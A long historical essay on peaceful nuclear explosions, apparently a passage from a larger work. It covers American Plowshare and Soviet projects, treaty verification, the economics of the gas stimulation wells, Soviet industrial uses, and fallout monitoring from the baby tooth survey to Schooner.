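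The Soviet Union had agreed for the first time to let foreign observers onto its territory under an arms control treaty. The State Department called this a "singular breakthrough" in its telegram, which is a fair description given how long the two sides had argued about inspectors at Geneva.

The observers would have had few explosions to watch, though, because most Soviet peaceful explosions were far below the yield at which observers were allowed. The treaty also took fourteen years to enter into force. The State Department's *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1976) gives the date as 11 December 1990, more than two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion.

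By then the two governments had written a stricter protocol. It required detailed notice of any explosion above 35 kilotons and gave the other side time to decide whether to send inspectors. It also restricted explosions of that size in large underground cavities, which reduced the old worry that a cavity could muffle a test. Neither country used these procedures for a peaceful explosion, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

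### Peaceful explosions under a complete ban

The 1976 treaty was helped by the fact that weapons tests up to 150 kilotons were still legal. A government could test a 20-kiloton warhead openly at its own test site, with whatever instruments it wanted, so it had no reason to disguise the test as a gas project and answer questions about rock samples.

A complete ban on weapons tests would remove that advantage. If peaceful explosions were exempt, they would be the only legal way to set off a nuclear device, and even McCone's "go-no go" result would be valuable. Measuring the yield would not help much, because a designer could learn something useful from an explosion of any size. According to the American documents of 1976, the two governments had not settled whether any system for peaceful explosions could be compatible with a complete ban.

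Ten years later the American government's answer was that they could not be told apart. It held that a comprehensive treaty would have to ban all peaceful explosions because of their overlap with weapons research, which Livermore conceded in *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*. Livermore had run Plowshare, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the overlap. Eisenhower's science advisers had taken a position close to the government's in 1960, but they had left room for a program that the United States could conduct openly.

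That exception is the best remaining argument for peaceful explosions under a complete ban. Governments could have agreed to use only one old design and let inspectors examine it. Weapons designers would have learned much less from it than from a new device, and it might have worked for some contained explosions. But this restriction would have ruled out the new low-fission explosives that the canal plans depended on, and revealing the design could have helped other countries build a bomb.

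Governments could therefore verify a peaceful purpose only in a limited sense. Observers with the right access could confirm that a project existed and that each explosion had the declared yield, but not that the designers had learned nothing useful for weapons. Designers could have learned such things even from a project sincerely meant to dig a canal.

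## Did the promised benefits appear?

The companies that joined Plowshare wanted something they could sell. For most of them that was natural gas, which the United States was running short of. In April 1974 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, reported that fifteen interstate pipeline companies had cut deliveries in the winter of 1972–73. Yet gas companies estimated that three basins in Wyoming, Colorado and Utah held 17 trillion cubic meters of gas, in rock too dense for ordinary wells to drain at a profit. Half of that gas would have equaled more than twelve years of American production.

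### Three gas wells

An ordinary gas well is only a few inches wide, so gas in dense rock reaches it very slowly. The chimney left by a nuclear explosion acts as a well roughly a hundred meters across, with cracks that extend farther. Before Gasbuggy, the first experiment, its planners thought conventional methods could recover only 13 percent of the gas in place, according to AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists. According to Pell, they forecast 67 percent for the nuclear method.

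GAO collected cost and output figures for all three experiments. The cost figures leave out the nuclear material and federal employees' pay, so the true costs were higher.

| | Gasbuggy | Rulison | Rio Blanco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 1967 | September 1969 | May 1973 |
| Place | San Juan Basin, New Mexico | Piceance Basin, Colorado | Piceance Basin, Colorado |
| Explosives | One of 29 kilotons | One of 40 kilotons | Three of 33 kilotons |
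| Depth | 1,292 m | 2,568 m | 1,780 to 2,039 m |
| Cost | $5.7 million | About $8 million | About $8.4 million |
| Companies' share | 40% | 80% | 85% |
| Gas expected beforehand | 105 million cubic meters | 48 to 200 million | 570 to 710 million |
| Gas expected after tests | 25 million cubic meters | 57 to 170 million | No new estimate by early 1974 |

The explosions went almost exactly as the engineers had predicted. Gasbuggy's chimney was 333 feet tall instead of the predicted 334, and Rulison's was also within a foot of the forecast. Gas output was harder to predict, and after tests at Gasbuggy the estimate fell to a quarter of the original. A Bureau of Mines official told GAO that the geology differed from what the forecasters had assumed. He also suspected that the cracks around both chimneys were closing under the weight of the rock, while AEC officials thought the same tests showed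 that the cracks were still open.

Gasbuggy was still expected to produce at least five times as much gas as conventional wells nearby. But its cost divided by its expected output was more than $6 per thousand cubic feet (28 cubic meters), while new conventional gas in the region cost about 23 cents at the well. A routine well would cost less than an instrumented experiment, but it would have to cost far less to compete with conventional gas.

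Rulison looked better at first. It produced nearly 6 million cubic meters of gas in a month, which Pell equates to six years of normal production there. But the first month's output overstates a nuclear well's long-term production rate, because the gas collected in the chimney comes out before the slower flow from the surrounding rock takes over. Rulison's sponsors expected the well to produce about five times as much as its neighbors over its life.

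AEC officials told GAO that even before Gasbuggy they had believed a single explosive could not release enough gas to be profitable. Rio Blanco used three, stacked in one hole and fired together, with the aim of merging their chimneys into a column about 430 meters tall. Production tests began on 14 November 1973 and stopped six days later, partly because pressure was falling so fast. The chimneys had not joined, and gas was coming only from the top one, according to GAO. Pell reports the reverse, with no gas in the top chimney, but GAO was writing within months of the tests.

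No company ever sold gas from any of the three wells. GAO found in 1974 that the AEC had received no request to distribute Rulison's gas commercially and so had not ruled on it. The reason that gas went unsold is therefore less clear than Pell's account of an AEC refusal suggests. An official at one interested gas company said that his firm would not apply until commercial development looked imminent, and that Rio Blanco had been a disappointment. Selling the gas widely would also have required a rule change, because each household that burned it would otherwise have needed a license to use radioactive material.

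### How much of the money could come back

The AEC estimated that the federal government spent $33.7 million on gas stimulation in fiscal years 1964 to 1973, and that private firms spent about $46 million. The three experiments account for only $22 million of the roughly $80 million total. Another $20 million in federal money went to general research and development, and the companies spent $15.5 million on staff to keep up with the technology.

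An often-repeated estimate holds that 25 years of gas production could have paid back only 15 to 40 percent of the investment. The Nevada National Security Site's fact sheet gives this estimate without naming its source, and puts the investment by 1974 at about $82 million. The same sentences appear in an earlier fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy, and the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Project Gasbuggy tests Nuclear "Fracking"* attributes them to a report the department issued in September 2011. The estimate therefore traces back to the department that inherited Plowshare, but these passages do not show how it was calculated.

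GAO's figures allow a rough check. The revised estimates for Gasbuggy and Rulison, plus the full original forecast for Rio Blanco, come to between 23 and 32 billion cubic feet. At 23 cents per thousand cubic feet, that gas would have been worth:

23 billion cubic feet × $0.23 per thousand = about $5.3 million

32 billion cubic feet × $0.23 per thousand = about $7.4 million

This is only 6 to 9 percent of $82 million. At a price of $1, it would be 28 to 39 percent. The published range is therefore plausible only at prices well above those of the early 1970s and if Rio Blanco had worked as planned. Without Rio Blanco, even $1 gas would have returned less than a tenth of the $82 million.

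A research program does not have to recover its costs from three test wells, and AEC officials told GAO that they had never designed the experiments to prove commercial feasibility. A fairer question is whether a routine nuclear well could have competed with other ways of getting the same gas.

### Hydraulic fracturing

The main competitor was hydraulic fracturing. A crew pumps fluid into a well under enough pressure to crack the rock, and grains of sand or a similar material hold the cracks open. Companies had used the method in thousands of wells, but not successfully in the deep, dense rock of the Rocky Mountain basins. Some of the sands and clays there could swell when wet and block the gas. The gas also lay as deep as 4,800 meters, and reaching it would take far more fluid than usual, an approach known as massive hydraulic fracturing. Crews had achieved the necessary fluid volume, pumping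 rate, depth and crack length, but never all in the same well.

In April 1973 a task force for the Federal Power Commission, which regulated gas prices, compared the costs of the two methods and found fracturing cheaper under most circumstances. Half of its 24 members were federal officials, including some from the AEC, and the others came from universities and the gas industry. Their estimates for the nuclear method left out about 10 cents per thousand cubic feet for equipment to cool the gas, remove carbon dioxide and dispose of radioactive water. Adding this cost makes fracturing cheaper in every case they calculated.

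GAO then varied the assumptions for the Green River Basin in Wyoming. These are its estimates for 1980, per thousand cubic feet, assuming a 15 percent return on investment:

| Assumptions | Nuclear | Hydraulic fracturing |
|---|---|---|
| The task force's own | $0.66, or $0.76 with the extra equipment | $0.63 |
| Best case for each method | $0.51 | $0.63 |
| Worst case for each method | $1.10 | $0.89 |

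The nuclear method does better only in the best case, and that case is hard to believe. It leaves out the extra equipment and assumes that a 100-kiloton explosive would cost $250,000, when the AEC's latest published estimate, from 1964, was $450,000. All the nuclear figures depend on firing four to six such explosives in the same hole, one after another, which nobody had tried. The AEC had planned to test this with five explosives in Wyoming, in the Wagon Wheel experiment, but by 1974 it had not decided whether to ask for the money.

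The estimates for fracturing were uncertain too. They were based on cracks 500 feet long. A 1972 White House study had used 275 feet and found nuclear explosives cheaper in two of the three basins. Officials at the Bureau of Mines and two companies with fracturing experience told GAO that 500 feet was reasonable.

The nuclear method needed only a quarter as many wells, but the task force calculated that recovering 40 to 50 percent of the gas would require setting off 29,680 explosives of 100 kilotons each over 35 to 65 years. That is more than one a day, each with over six times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. AEC and Livermore officials considered the estimate reasonable. The Department of the Interior also warned that the explosions could collapse nearby oil shale mines, so companies might have had to choose between the gas and the shale oil.

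In April 1973, a month before Rio Blanco, hydraulic fracturing therefore became the cheaper method by estimated cost. It still had to be proven in the field, and GAO wanted more testing of both methods. Before fiscal year 1974, the government had spent $33.7 million on the nuclear method and nothing on massive hydraulic fracturing. Congress then gave the AEC $800,000 to evaluate the competing method, and officials tentatively planned a trial near the Rio Blanco site.

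In 1976, Pell reports, a representative of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the AEC's development work, told a conference that nuclear fracturing "at its present stage is not commercially attractive". Companies have since used hydraulic fracturing to produce gas from the same basins, so the benefit was real but did not require nuclear explosives.

### Canals and reservoirs

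Digging was supposed to bring the largest savings, but neither country ever dug a canal with nuclear explosives. Congress authorized $17.5 million to study a sea-level route across Central America. In December 1970, the study's commissioners concluded that canal policy should not yet count on nuclear excavation. Pell describes this as a finding that the method was not technologically feasible, which is somewhat stronger than their conclusion, since the commissioners still expected it to work someday.

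Plowshare had little experience with rows of nuclear charges. It had fired only one, Buggy, with explosives of 1.1 kilotons each. By comparison, the Soviet plan for the Pechora canal called for firing up to 20 explosives at a time, with a combined yield of up to 3 megatons.

Soviet engineers came closer to a realistic trial in March 1971, with an experiment called Taiga on the route of that canal. According to Nordyke, they buried three 15-kiloton explosives about 127 meters deep, in a line through waterlogged sediment. The blasts made a trench 700 meters long and 340 meters wide, almost 50 percent larger than expected. But its sides slid inward until they sloped at only 8 to 10 degrees, leaving the trench 10 to 15 meters deep. More than half of the section that planners wanted to dig with nuclear explosives ran through similar ground.

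Taiga's sediment differed from the clay shale in Panama, so the result did not directly refute John Kelly's hopes for stable slopes there, but it showed why Commissioner Hill had wanted evidence from real craters. Soviet scientists remained optimistic and were still presenting plans for their canal in 1975, but they never fired another row of charges for it.

Chagan did produce useful reservoirs. Its crater held 6.4 million cubic meters of water after the spring melt, with another 10 million behind the raised lip. Slumping later reduced the crater's capacity by about a quarter, but people were still using the reservoirs to water cattle in the 1990s. Soviet officials said that dry regions needed more than 50 reservoirs of 3 to 5 million cubic meters each, but the program built no more on that scale.

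Three later explosions near the Caspian Sea, of 31 to 84 kilotons, were officially experiments in using deep explosions to sink the ground and form reservoirs. Two left craters, but nobody is known to have used them for water. Russian newspapers later reported that the real purpose was to find a test site for megaton weapons. The reports are unconfirmed, but Nordyke considers them consistent with the history of Soviet weapons testing. If the reports are right, the reservoir experiments were a cover for weapons work, which is what critics suspected of Plowshare.

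### Closing runaway gas wells

Contained explosions achieved much more for the Soviet program. Nordyke counts five applications that entered industrial use. His Livermore background gave him some reason to favor the technology, and he relied heavily on publications from Russia's atomic energy ministry, whose predecessor had set off the explosions. But he reports many failures and often complains that the ministry released too little data to judge the results.

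The clearest success began in December 1963, when drillers lost control of a well in the Urtabulak gas field in Uzbekistan. The well burned for almost three years and wasted more than 12 million cubic meters of gas a day, enough to supply a city the size of St. Petersburg. The 20-year output that Gasbuggy's sponsors estimated after testing would have replaced about two days of this loss.

Attempts to cap the burning gas well at the surface forced gas into neighboring wells, and the gas contained enough poisonous hydrogen sulfide to endanger the crews. Reaching the well underground was difficult because nobody had recorded the exact path of its lower part. A nuclear explosion could squeeze shut any hole within about 25 to 50 meters, so it did not have to hit the well precisely. Engineers drilled a slanting hole to within an estimated 35 meters of the well and fired a 30-kiloton explosive in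 a thick layer of clay. The fire went out 23 seconds later.

| Well or project | Year | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urtabulak, Uzbekistan | 1966 | 30 kilotons | Sealed in 23 seconds |
| Pamuk, Uzbekistan | 1968 | 47 kilotons | Gas stopped after seven days |
| Crater, Turkmenistan | 1972 | 14 kilotons | Sealed |
| Fakel, Ukraine | 1972 | 3.8 kilotons | Sealed |
| Pyrite, northern Russia | 1981 | 37.6 kilotons | Failed |

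Pyrite may have failed because engineers had the wrong position for the runaway well. Nordyke gives no costs for these operations, but the loss at Urtabulak was so large that the explosion there was very probably worth its price. He thinks techniques available in the United States might have closed the wells without a nuclear explosive, but the benefit was still real for Soviet engineers, who had already tried their own methods at Urtabulak and Pamuk.

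### Seismic sounding

Seismic sounding was the largest Soviet application. From 1971 to 1988 the Ministry of Geology set off 39 explosions along 15 lines, each 1,500 to 4,000 kilometers long. A typical line had three or four explosions, with hundreds of portable seismometers between them, many delivered by helicopter. Chemical explosions had shown the structure of the crust to depths of 30 or 40 kilometers. The nuclear explosions showed structure down to 200 or 300 kilometers.

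That was a scientific gain that chemical explosives could not easily have matched. Its commercial value is less certain. The atomic energy ministry claims that the data confirmed about twenty deposits of gas and related liquids in Siberia, but drillers look for gas in the top few kilometers of the crust, where other seismic methods also work. Nordyke expects the data to be useful mainly for understanding the earth's structure, but the geology ministry limited that use by withholding much of the data for years. Three of the explosions leaked radioactive gas, one of them seriously. Nordyke gives no figures to support his view that the work was worth its cost.

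### Storage caverns in salt

The 25 explosions for storage met an immediate need in the gas industry. New gas fields near Orenburg and Astrakhan produced condensate, a valuable liquid that comes up with the gas. This condensate contained hydrogen sulfide, so storing it on the surface required expensive tanks that could withstand pressure and corrosion. A cavern in salt avoided the corrosion. At Orenburg, a 15-kiloton explosion in 1971 made a 50,000-cubic-meter cavern, which entered industrial use in 1974 when the first part of a large processing plant was finished.

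The three main storage projects created more than 800,000 cubic meters of space. Nordyke reports that the caverns at Astrakhan allowed production to begin significantly earlier than ordinary storage would have.

The method's most serious problems also occurred at Astrakhan. Operators filled seven of the 15 caverns there with condensate, used two for waste and held six in reserve. From 1987 they noticed that the empty caverns were shrinking, because nothing inside pushed back against the salt. Some lost up to 40 percent of their volume, and five of the six filled with water. A cavern at the Karachaganak field in Kazakhstan also flooded. Water is a particular problem because it dissolves the salt that traps the radioactive residue.

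Industry used some of the caverns, though not always for as long as it had hoped. But such caverns can be made without nuclear explosions. Companies elsewhere commonly pump in water to dissolve the salt, which takes longer but leaves no radioactive residue. Nordyke doesn't compare the costs of the two methods, and a fair comparison would have to include the cost of sealing the flooded caverns and monitoring them indefinitely.

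### Oil, waste and ore

Soviet results in oil and gas stimulation look better than Plowshare's. The first project, Butane, began in 1965 in an aging oil field in Bashkiria, where output had fallen to about 100 tons a month. About 20 wells then produced roughly 40 percent more than engineers had projected without the explosions. The reported gain at another oil project was 60 to 80 percent. At Neva, a field in Siberia, gas flow from one exploratory well rose from at most 5,000 cubic meters a day to more than 100,000 over a 75-day trial.

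These comparisons are weaker than they seem. The gain at the oil fields is measured against a projection of production without the explosions, and the people who made that projection were hardly neutral. The Neva figure comes from a short test, and a second well there lost more than a third of its average flow by the end of a two-month trial. Other projects have no published results. At Grifon, an oil field near Perm, production rose by 50 to 60 percent, but radioactive contamination later spread to about 65 wells, and refineries in the region would not take the oil.

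The Soviet Union never used nuclear explosions to stimulate oil and gas production on an industrial scale. The explosions probably did raise output at several sites. But oil companies already had other ways to do this, such as injecting water or gas, and Nordyke does not show that nuclear explosives were cheaper.

Deep waste disposal may have been a better use. A 1973 explosion shattered rock two kilometers underground, and a soda factory pumped more than 23 million cubic meters of waste into it between 1976 and 1993. The solids suspended in the waste would soon have clogged an ordinary disposal well. Nordyke calls this use highly successful and finds it curious that the Soviet program tried it at only two sites.

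Breaking ore was less useful. Two experiments on the Kola Peninsula, in 1972 and 1984, broke up more than 1.5 million tons of phosphate ore, and miners removed 396,000 tons of it. As of 1994, that ore had not been hauled away because nobody had built the road needed to move it.

### How good the cost evidence is

Nordyke reports the ministry's estimates of 100 million rubles in gains at Neva and between 170 and 270 million in savings from the two waste sites. But he does not compare these figures with the cost of the explosives, the drilling or the later cleanup. Soviet prices were also a poor guide to value, because planners set many of them. More than 100 sites now contain buried high-level radioactivity, and Nordyke writes that somebody will have to monitor them forever.

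The geology ministry kept ordering seismic explosions for 17 years, and the gas industry ordered more caverns after the first ones worked. These repeat orders are some evidence that the ministries found the explosions useful, but it is unclear what they paid for the explosives. A ministry that got them free or at a discount might have continued with a use that was not worth its full cost.

The Soviet record also makes it harder to blame public fear for the lost benefits. The program was secret, and people living near the sites rarely knew about it until the late 1980s. Nordyke nevertheless suggests that resistance to radioactive products helped keep oil stimulation from spreading. Residents could hardly have stopped a program they did not know about, so the ministries probably had their own reasons for limiting some of its most promising uses to a few sites.

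## What fallout measurements showed and how they were used

Americans had been reading about fallout for years before Plowshare's first explosion. Open-air weapons tests first caused alarm, and by the mid-1950s people were also worried about the food supply. In 1955 the AEC measured radioactivity in milk around St. Louis as part of Project Sunshine. The next year a Public Health Service report suggested that the region was a "hot spot", according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

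Four radioactive substances come up repeatedly in the measurements. The half-life of each is the time in which half of it decays. The AEC's handbook *Public Safety and Underground Nuclear Detonations* (1971) gives these values:

| Substance | Half-life | Main route to people |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 8 days | Fresh milk, then the thyroid gland |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | Water and natural gas |
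| Strontium-90 | 28 years | Milk and other food, then bones and teeth |
| Cesium-137 | 30 years | Meat, milk and other food |

### Strontium in baby teeth

Strontium-90 behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and from milk into children's bones and teeth. In 1958 Herman Kalckar, a biochemist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed collecting baby teeth to measure how much of it children absorbed. The crown of a tooth hardly changes once it has formed, so a tooth lost at six or seven still contains strontium-90 from what the child and its mother ate years earlier.

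A new citizens' group in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, took up the idea that year. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the work. Volunteers collected teeth through schools and appealed to children on local television, and each donor received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The group's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, called the teeth an "irreplaceable source of scientific information". By 1969 the survey had more than 300,000 teeth. It was independent of the AEC but had government funding, since the Public Health Service paid for the laboratory at Washington University's dental school.

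*Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961) reported on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Teeth and bones that grew under the same conditions took up strontium and calcium in the same ratio. Researchers could therefore test teeth instead of bones, which they couldn't collect from living children.

The laboratory later found a simple relation between teeth and milk, which Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, expressed as:

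strontium-90 in the tooth crown = K × strontium-90 in milk

Both amounts are in picocuries per gram of calcium, and one picocurie is about two atomic decays a minute. For bottle-fed children, K was 0.63 for incisors and 0.77 for second molars. St. Louis milk averaged 20 picocuries in the first half of 1964, so the equation gives about 15 for a second molar. The highest average the laboratory measured was 14.6, for children born around that time.

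The average strontium-90 in incisors rose from 0.45 picocuries for children born in 1952–54 to a peak of 10.6 for those born in late 1963 and early 1964, a factor of about 24. The Missouri Encyclopedia reports a thirty-fold rise since 1951, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* a fifty-fold rise between children born in 1950 and in 1963. Because the starting value is so close to zero, small differences in it change these ratios greatly. Compared with St. Louis children born in 1957, those born the same year from New Orleans and east Texas had 23 percent more strontium-90 in their teeth, and those from California had about half as much.

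The survey's political influence is easy to overstate. Eisenhower's pause in testing began in the autumn of 1958, before the survey's laboratory opened in 1961, although the Missouri Encyclopedia says the survey probably contributed to the pause. The survey could have had more effect on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Eric Reiss, a professor of medicine and Louise's husband, presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty. But senators could not have seen the highest figures, which came from children born in 1963, because those children would not lose their baby teeth until about 1970.

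The teeth showed that children had been exposed to strontium-90, but not whether it had made them ill. Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of these levels were unknown, and Mangano, Gaus and colleagues (2023) were still working on that question half a century later in *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths*. The strontium came mainly from the large American and Soviet tests in the open air, not from Plowshare. Levels in St. Louis milk fell quickly from 1964 to 1967 because those tests had ended, even though the AEC was still making craters in Nevada. But people had learned from the survey to ask what fallout did after it landed, and Plowshare's planners soon faced the same question.

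### Project Chariot's 42 studies

In Alaska, biologists traced fallout through a different food chain. They were there because of Project Chariot, the plan to blast a harbor at Cape Thompson. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Plowshare Program Fact Sheet, Project Chariot* (1962) describes three versions of the plan:

| Version | Explosives | Total yield | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Two of 1 megaton, two of 200 kilotons | 2.4 megatons | A commercial harbor |
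| Spring 1959 | Two of 200 kilotons, three of 20 kilotons | 460 kilotons | An excavation experiment |
| By 1962 | One of 200 kilotons, four of 20 kilotons | 280 kilotons | An experiment that included a row of charges |

Other accounts list five or six explosives in the first version but give the same total yield. The AEC gave up the commercial aim after surveys in the summer of 1958 cast doubt on the mineral deposits that the harbor was supposed to serve. Teller was still promoting the harbor in June 1959.

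The site was 32 miles from Point Hope, which had about 324 residents, and 40 miles from Kivalina, which had 142. The craters would have covered less than a fifth of a square mile, but the AEC asked to use about 1,600 square miles of public land. The official notice gave the area as 40 square miles, and the government took more than seven months to correct the figure.

The AEC estimated that about 3 percent of the radioactivity would reach the surface or the air. That sounds small, but the explosions were large. Pell reports that the later designs used fission explosives. If all 280 kilotons came from fission, the release would have been:

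280 kilotons × 0.03 = 8.4 kilotons' worth of fission products

This is more than half of what the Hiroshima bomb produced.

The AEC had chosen the site before it studied the ecology. Biologists at the University of Alaska objected, and in February 1959 the AEC appointed a committee on environmental studies. John Wolfe, an ecologist on the AEC's staff, chaired it, and the other members came from outside the agency. Fieldwork began in May and covered weather, geology, the ocean, plants and animals. The resulting 42 studies eventually filled 1,200 pages.

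The biologists' most important finding was how fallout travels from the air to people. Lichens have no roots and take much of what they need from air and rain, so they collect fallout and keep it for years. Caribou eat the lichens, and the Inupiat ate the caribou. The biologists could trace radioactivity along this chain without any Chariot explosion because weapons tests elsewhere had already contaminated the lichens.

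This changed the debate, because it meant that a small community that lived on caribou could take in more radioactivity than a city that received just as much fallout. Planners had treated remoteness as protection because fewer people would be under the cloud. Neither radiation readings on the ground nor national averages would show the difference in what people took in. To judge whether an explosion was safe, someone had to find out what the people nearby ate, preferably before choosing the site. Many people regard the Chariot volume as the first environmental impact statement, though it appeared several years before federal law required them.

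The studies did not prove that Chariot would hurt anyone. Identifying a route by which fallout could reach people is only the first step in calculating a dose, and the AEC maintained in August 1962 that the investigations had "not revealed any way" the project would endanger the inhabitants. Its Plowshare Advisory Committee also thought the explosion could be safe. The AEC called this committee's advice independent, although it had set the committee up and put an AEC chairman in charge. Point Hope's residents, who had organized against the project, had reason to want someone else to assess the risk.

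On 24 August 1962, seven weeks after the Sedan test made its crater in Nevada, the AEC postponed deciding whether to recommend Chariot to the President. It explained that other experiments had supplied, or could supply, some of the data.

### Gnome's vapor and Sedan's milk

The Gnome test in December 1961 was supposed to keep its radioactivity underground. More than 400 observers attended, including guests from 13 countries, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The ground above the explosion rose almost two meters. Minutes later, an "ominous-looking mushroom cloud" came out of the shaft, according to TIME, as quoted by Pell. Officials closed the exit road for a while and had cars in the area washed.

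The AEC's account, *Radioactivity Released by Underground Experiment Near Carlsbad, New Mexico*, describes the cloud as a white vapor that stayed close to the ground, passed east of Carlsbad and left small amounts of short-lived radioactivity for about ten miles. The rock directly above the explosion held, but vapor escaped up the access shaft. Health officials slaughtered five cattle before the test and five about a month afterwards, and found comparable radioactivity in both groups. The measured contamination was slight, but reporters whom the AEC had invited to watch a contained explosion saw it leak.

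Sedan was meant to break the surface, so its fallout could reach people. The main evidence on how much would reach them comes from Knapp (1963), a critic inside the AEC. In *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, he studied iodine-131 in milk after Sedan and two weapons tests in the summer of 1962. Cows graze over a large area and concentrate the iodine from the grass in their milk. A baby who drinks the milk concentrates the iodine again in a thyroid gland that weighs about two grams.

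Knapp worked out how much the usual ground readings could miss. The calculation starts with fallout that arrives 12 hours after an explosion and gives a reading of 1 milliroentgen (a unit of gamma-ray exposure) per hour.

- From the fallout outside the body, a person would receive about 30 milliroentgens in all, or roughly 0.03 rads, the unit for radiation that the body absorbs.
- From a liter of local milk a day, a small child's thyroid would receive 1.6 to 7.4 rads.

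The dose from milk was 50 to 250 times the dose from external radiation. For three ranches in the path of Sedan's fallout, Knapp estimated that a baby drinking a liter of fresh milk a day would have received 1.8, 3.2 and 6 rads to the thyroid. Natural background near the test site was about 220 milliroentgens a year, so the highest estimate equals about 27 years of background radiation, concentrated in the thyroid.

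These are estimates because the official monitors had not taken enough samples. Knapp concluded that after Sedan the monitors tested too few isolated family cows, and tested them too late, to detect milk with 10,000 to 100,000 picocuries of iodine per liter. The gap between measured and estimated levels was larger after Small Boy, a weapons test eight days later. The monitors' highest milk sample contained 9,000 picocuries per liter, but Knapp found evidence that some milk east of Salt Lake City had reached 200,000 and perhaps several times more.

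Ground readings by separate teams also differed, apparently by a factor of two or three. Scientists at the University of Utah were independently measuring milk and fallout. Knapp thought their work would be more useful if the AEC warned them of coming tests and let them calibrate their instruments against the government's. The report also recommended listing every family cow and dairy herd within 150 miles of the test site.

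### Palanquin and Schooner

Palanquin, a 4.3-kiloton explosion in April 1965, showed that engineers could also be wrong about how the ground would respond. It was buried at 85 meters, a scaled depth of about 56, which was somewhat deeper for its yield than Sedan. The crater and the level of radiation were both unexpected. Debris rose some 2,500 meters above the crater and nearly drifted into Canada. Iodine-131 later appeared in milk at Helena, Montana, almost 700 miles from the test site. But Palanquin was the only one of the five Plowshare crater tests from 1964 to 1968 that raised iodine levels in the Public Health Service's regular milk samples.

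Monitoring was much more thorough by December 1968, when the AEC fired Schooner, an explosion of about 31 kilotons. Aircraft followed the cloud, and teams on the ground looked for hot spots and tested milk. The upper part of the cloud crossed Utah and Colorado, while the lower part went north into Idaho and then east across Montana and North Dakota. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Final Report of Off-Site Surveillance for Project Schooner* lists the highest readings outside the test site:

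| Measurement | Place and distance | Highest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate anywhere | Beside a Nevada highway, 44 miles | 350 milliroentgens an hour |
| Exposure rate at a populated place | Diablo highway station, 47 miles | 8.5 milliroentgens an hour |
| Total for a resident wearing a dosimeter | Sheepherder near Adaven, Nevada, about 75 miles | 165 milliroentgens in ten days |
| Iodine-131 in milk | Near Abraham, Utah, 252 miles | 100 picocuries per liter |
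| Tritium in drinking water | Near Deeth, Nevada, 266 miles | 2,800 picocuries per liter |

The sheepherder received about nine months' worth of natural background radiation in ten days. The iodine figure is more reassuring, at no more than a hundredth of the levels Knapp thought monitors had missed in 1962. Iodine-131 comes from fission, so low levels would be expected if Livermore's cleaner designs worked. The most common radioactive substance was tungsten-187, which forms when neutrons strike tungsten and mostly decays within days.

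Some measurements still differed after monitoring improved. At the Diablo station, hand-held meters implied a total of 188 milliroentgens, while an automatic recorder gave 75. The position of the instruments may explain some of the difference. On an uninhabited summit nearby, a recorder and a dosimeter agreed closely, at 1,356 and 1,340 milliroentgens in little more than a day.

The agency concluded that Schooner had posed no health hazard to people outside the test site. Its laboratory had belonged to the Public Health Service at the time of the test, so the AEC did not make the measurements itself. But the laboratory worked under an agreement with the AEC and judged the results by the AEC's safety limits. It published them in June 1971, two and a half years after Schooner, which was the last nuclear explosion the United States used to make a crater.

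### Forecasts for a canal

A canal across Central America would have needed far larger explosions than Schooner, in a wet region with many more people. The forecast that up to 30,000 people might have to leave came from maps of the expected fallout along the possible routes. The canal commission still said it was confident that engineers could keep the effects of radioactivity to "insignificant levels".

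The two statements are compatible, because evacuation is one way to keep doses low. But the accuracy of an evacuation map depends on forecasts of wind and escaping radioactivity. Pell calls these maps "an illusion of control" and cites Palanquin as the reason for doubt. That may be too harsh, since planners could have added a wide safety margin. But a wider margin would have meant moving more people, and the lichen studies suggested that contaminated food might still be a concern after they returned home.

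### Tritium in the gas

The gas experiments exposed people to much less radiation. Gasbuggy's explosion stayed contained, and most of the radioactivity was released later, when operators deliberately burned off gas to test the well. The Public Health Service found the most tritium in its environmental samples in November 1968, when the operators were releasing the most.

The AEC forecast that Rio Blanco's neighbors would receive at most 1 percent of a year's natural background radiation. At the background level near the Nevada Test Site, that is about 2 milliroentgens, or roughly one seventy-fifth of what the sheepherder received from Schooner.

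There were other contaminants besides tritium. Pell recounts that the discovery of cesium-137 stopped the burning at Rio Blanco, and that tests in 1974 found strontium-90. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not allow the gas to be sold. The forecast dose from tritium was small, but this did little to help the company, which had not planned for the other contaminants.

### Soviet releases

Soviet citizens had far less information, and those who lived near peaceful explosions often did not know about them until the late 1980s. Foreign governments, however, learned quickly of the release from the Chagan explosion in January 1965. Monitors detected its cloud over Japan, and the United States complained that the debris had crossed a border.

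Other explosions released radioactivity by accident. Globus-1, a seismic explosion in the Ivanovo region northeast of Moscow, leaked in 1971. Kristall, a shallow explosion in Yakutia, in eastern Siberia, contaminated the land around it in 1974. It was meant to help build a dam for a diamond mine's waste. Kraton-3, a seismic explosion also in Yakutia, had a more serious leak in 1978.

The United States published its main findings on Schooner within three years. A comparable review of Soviet underground tests, *Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin, 2001), was prepared for the U.S. Geological Survey more than a decade after the last peaceful explosion. It followed the outline of *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study of American tests by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress.

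### How much the small doses settle

Plowshare's defenders could fairly reply that most of the predicted and measured doses were small. Contained explosions have an especially good record. *Radiological Effluents Released from U.S. Continental Tests 1961 Through 1992* (Schoengold, DeMarre and Kirkwood, 1996) lists 433 American tests that released some radioactivity, only 52 of which released it beyond the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a person standing at the worst point on the Nevada site's boundary during every test from 1971 to 1988 would have received a dose equal to 32 extra minutes of natural background radiation.

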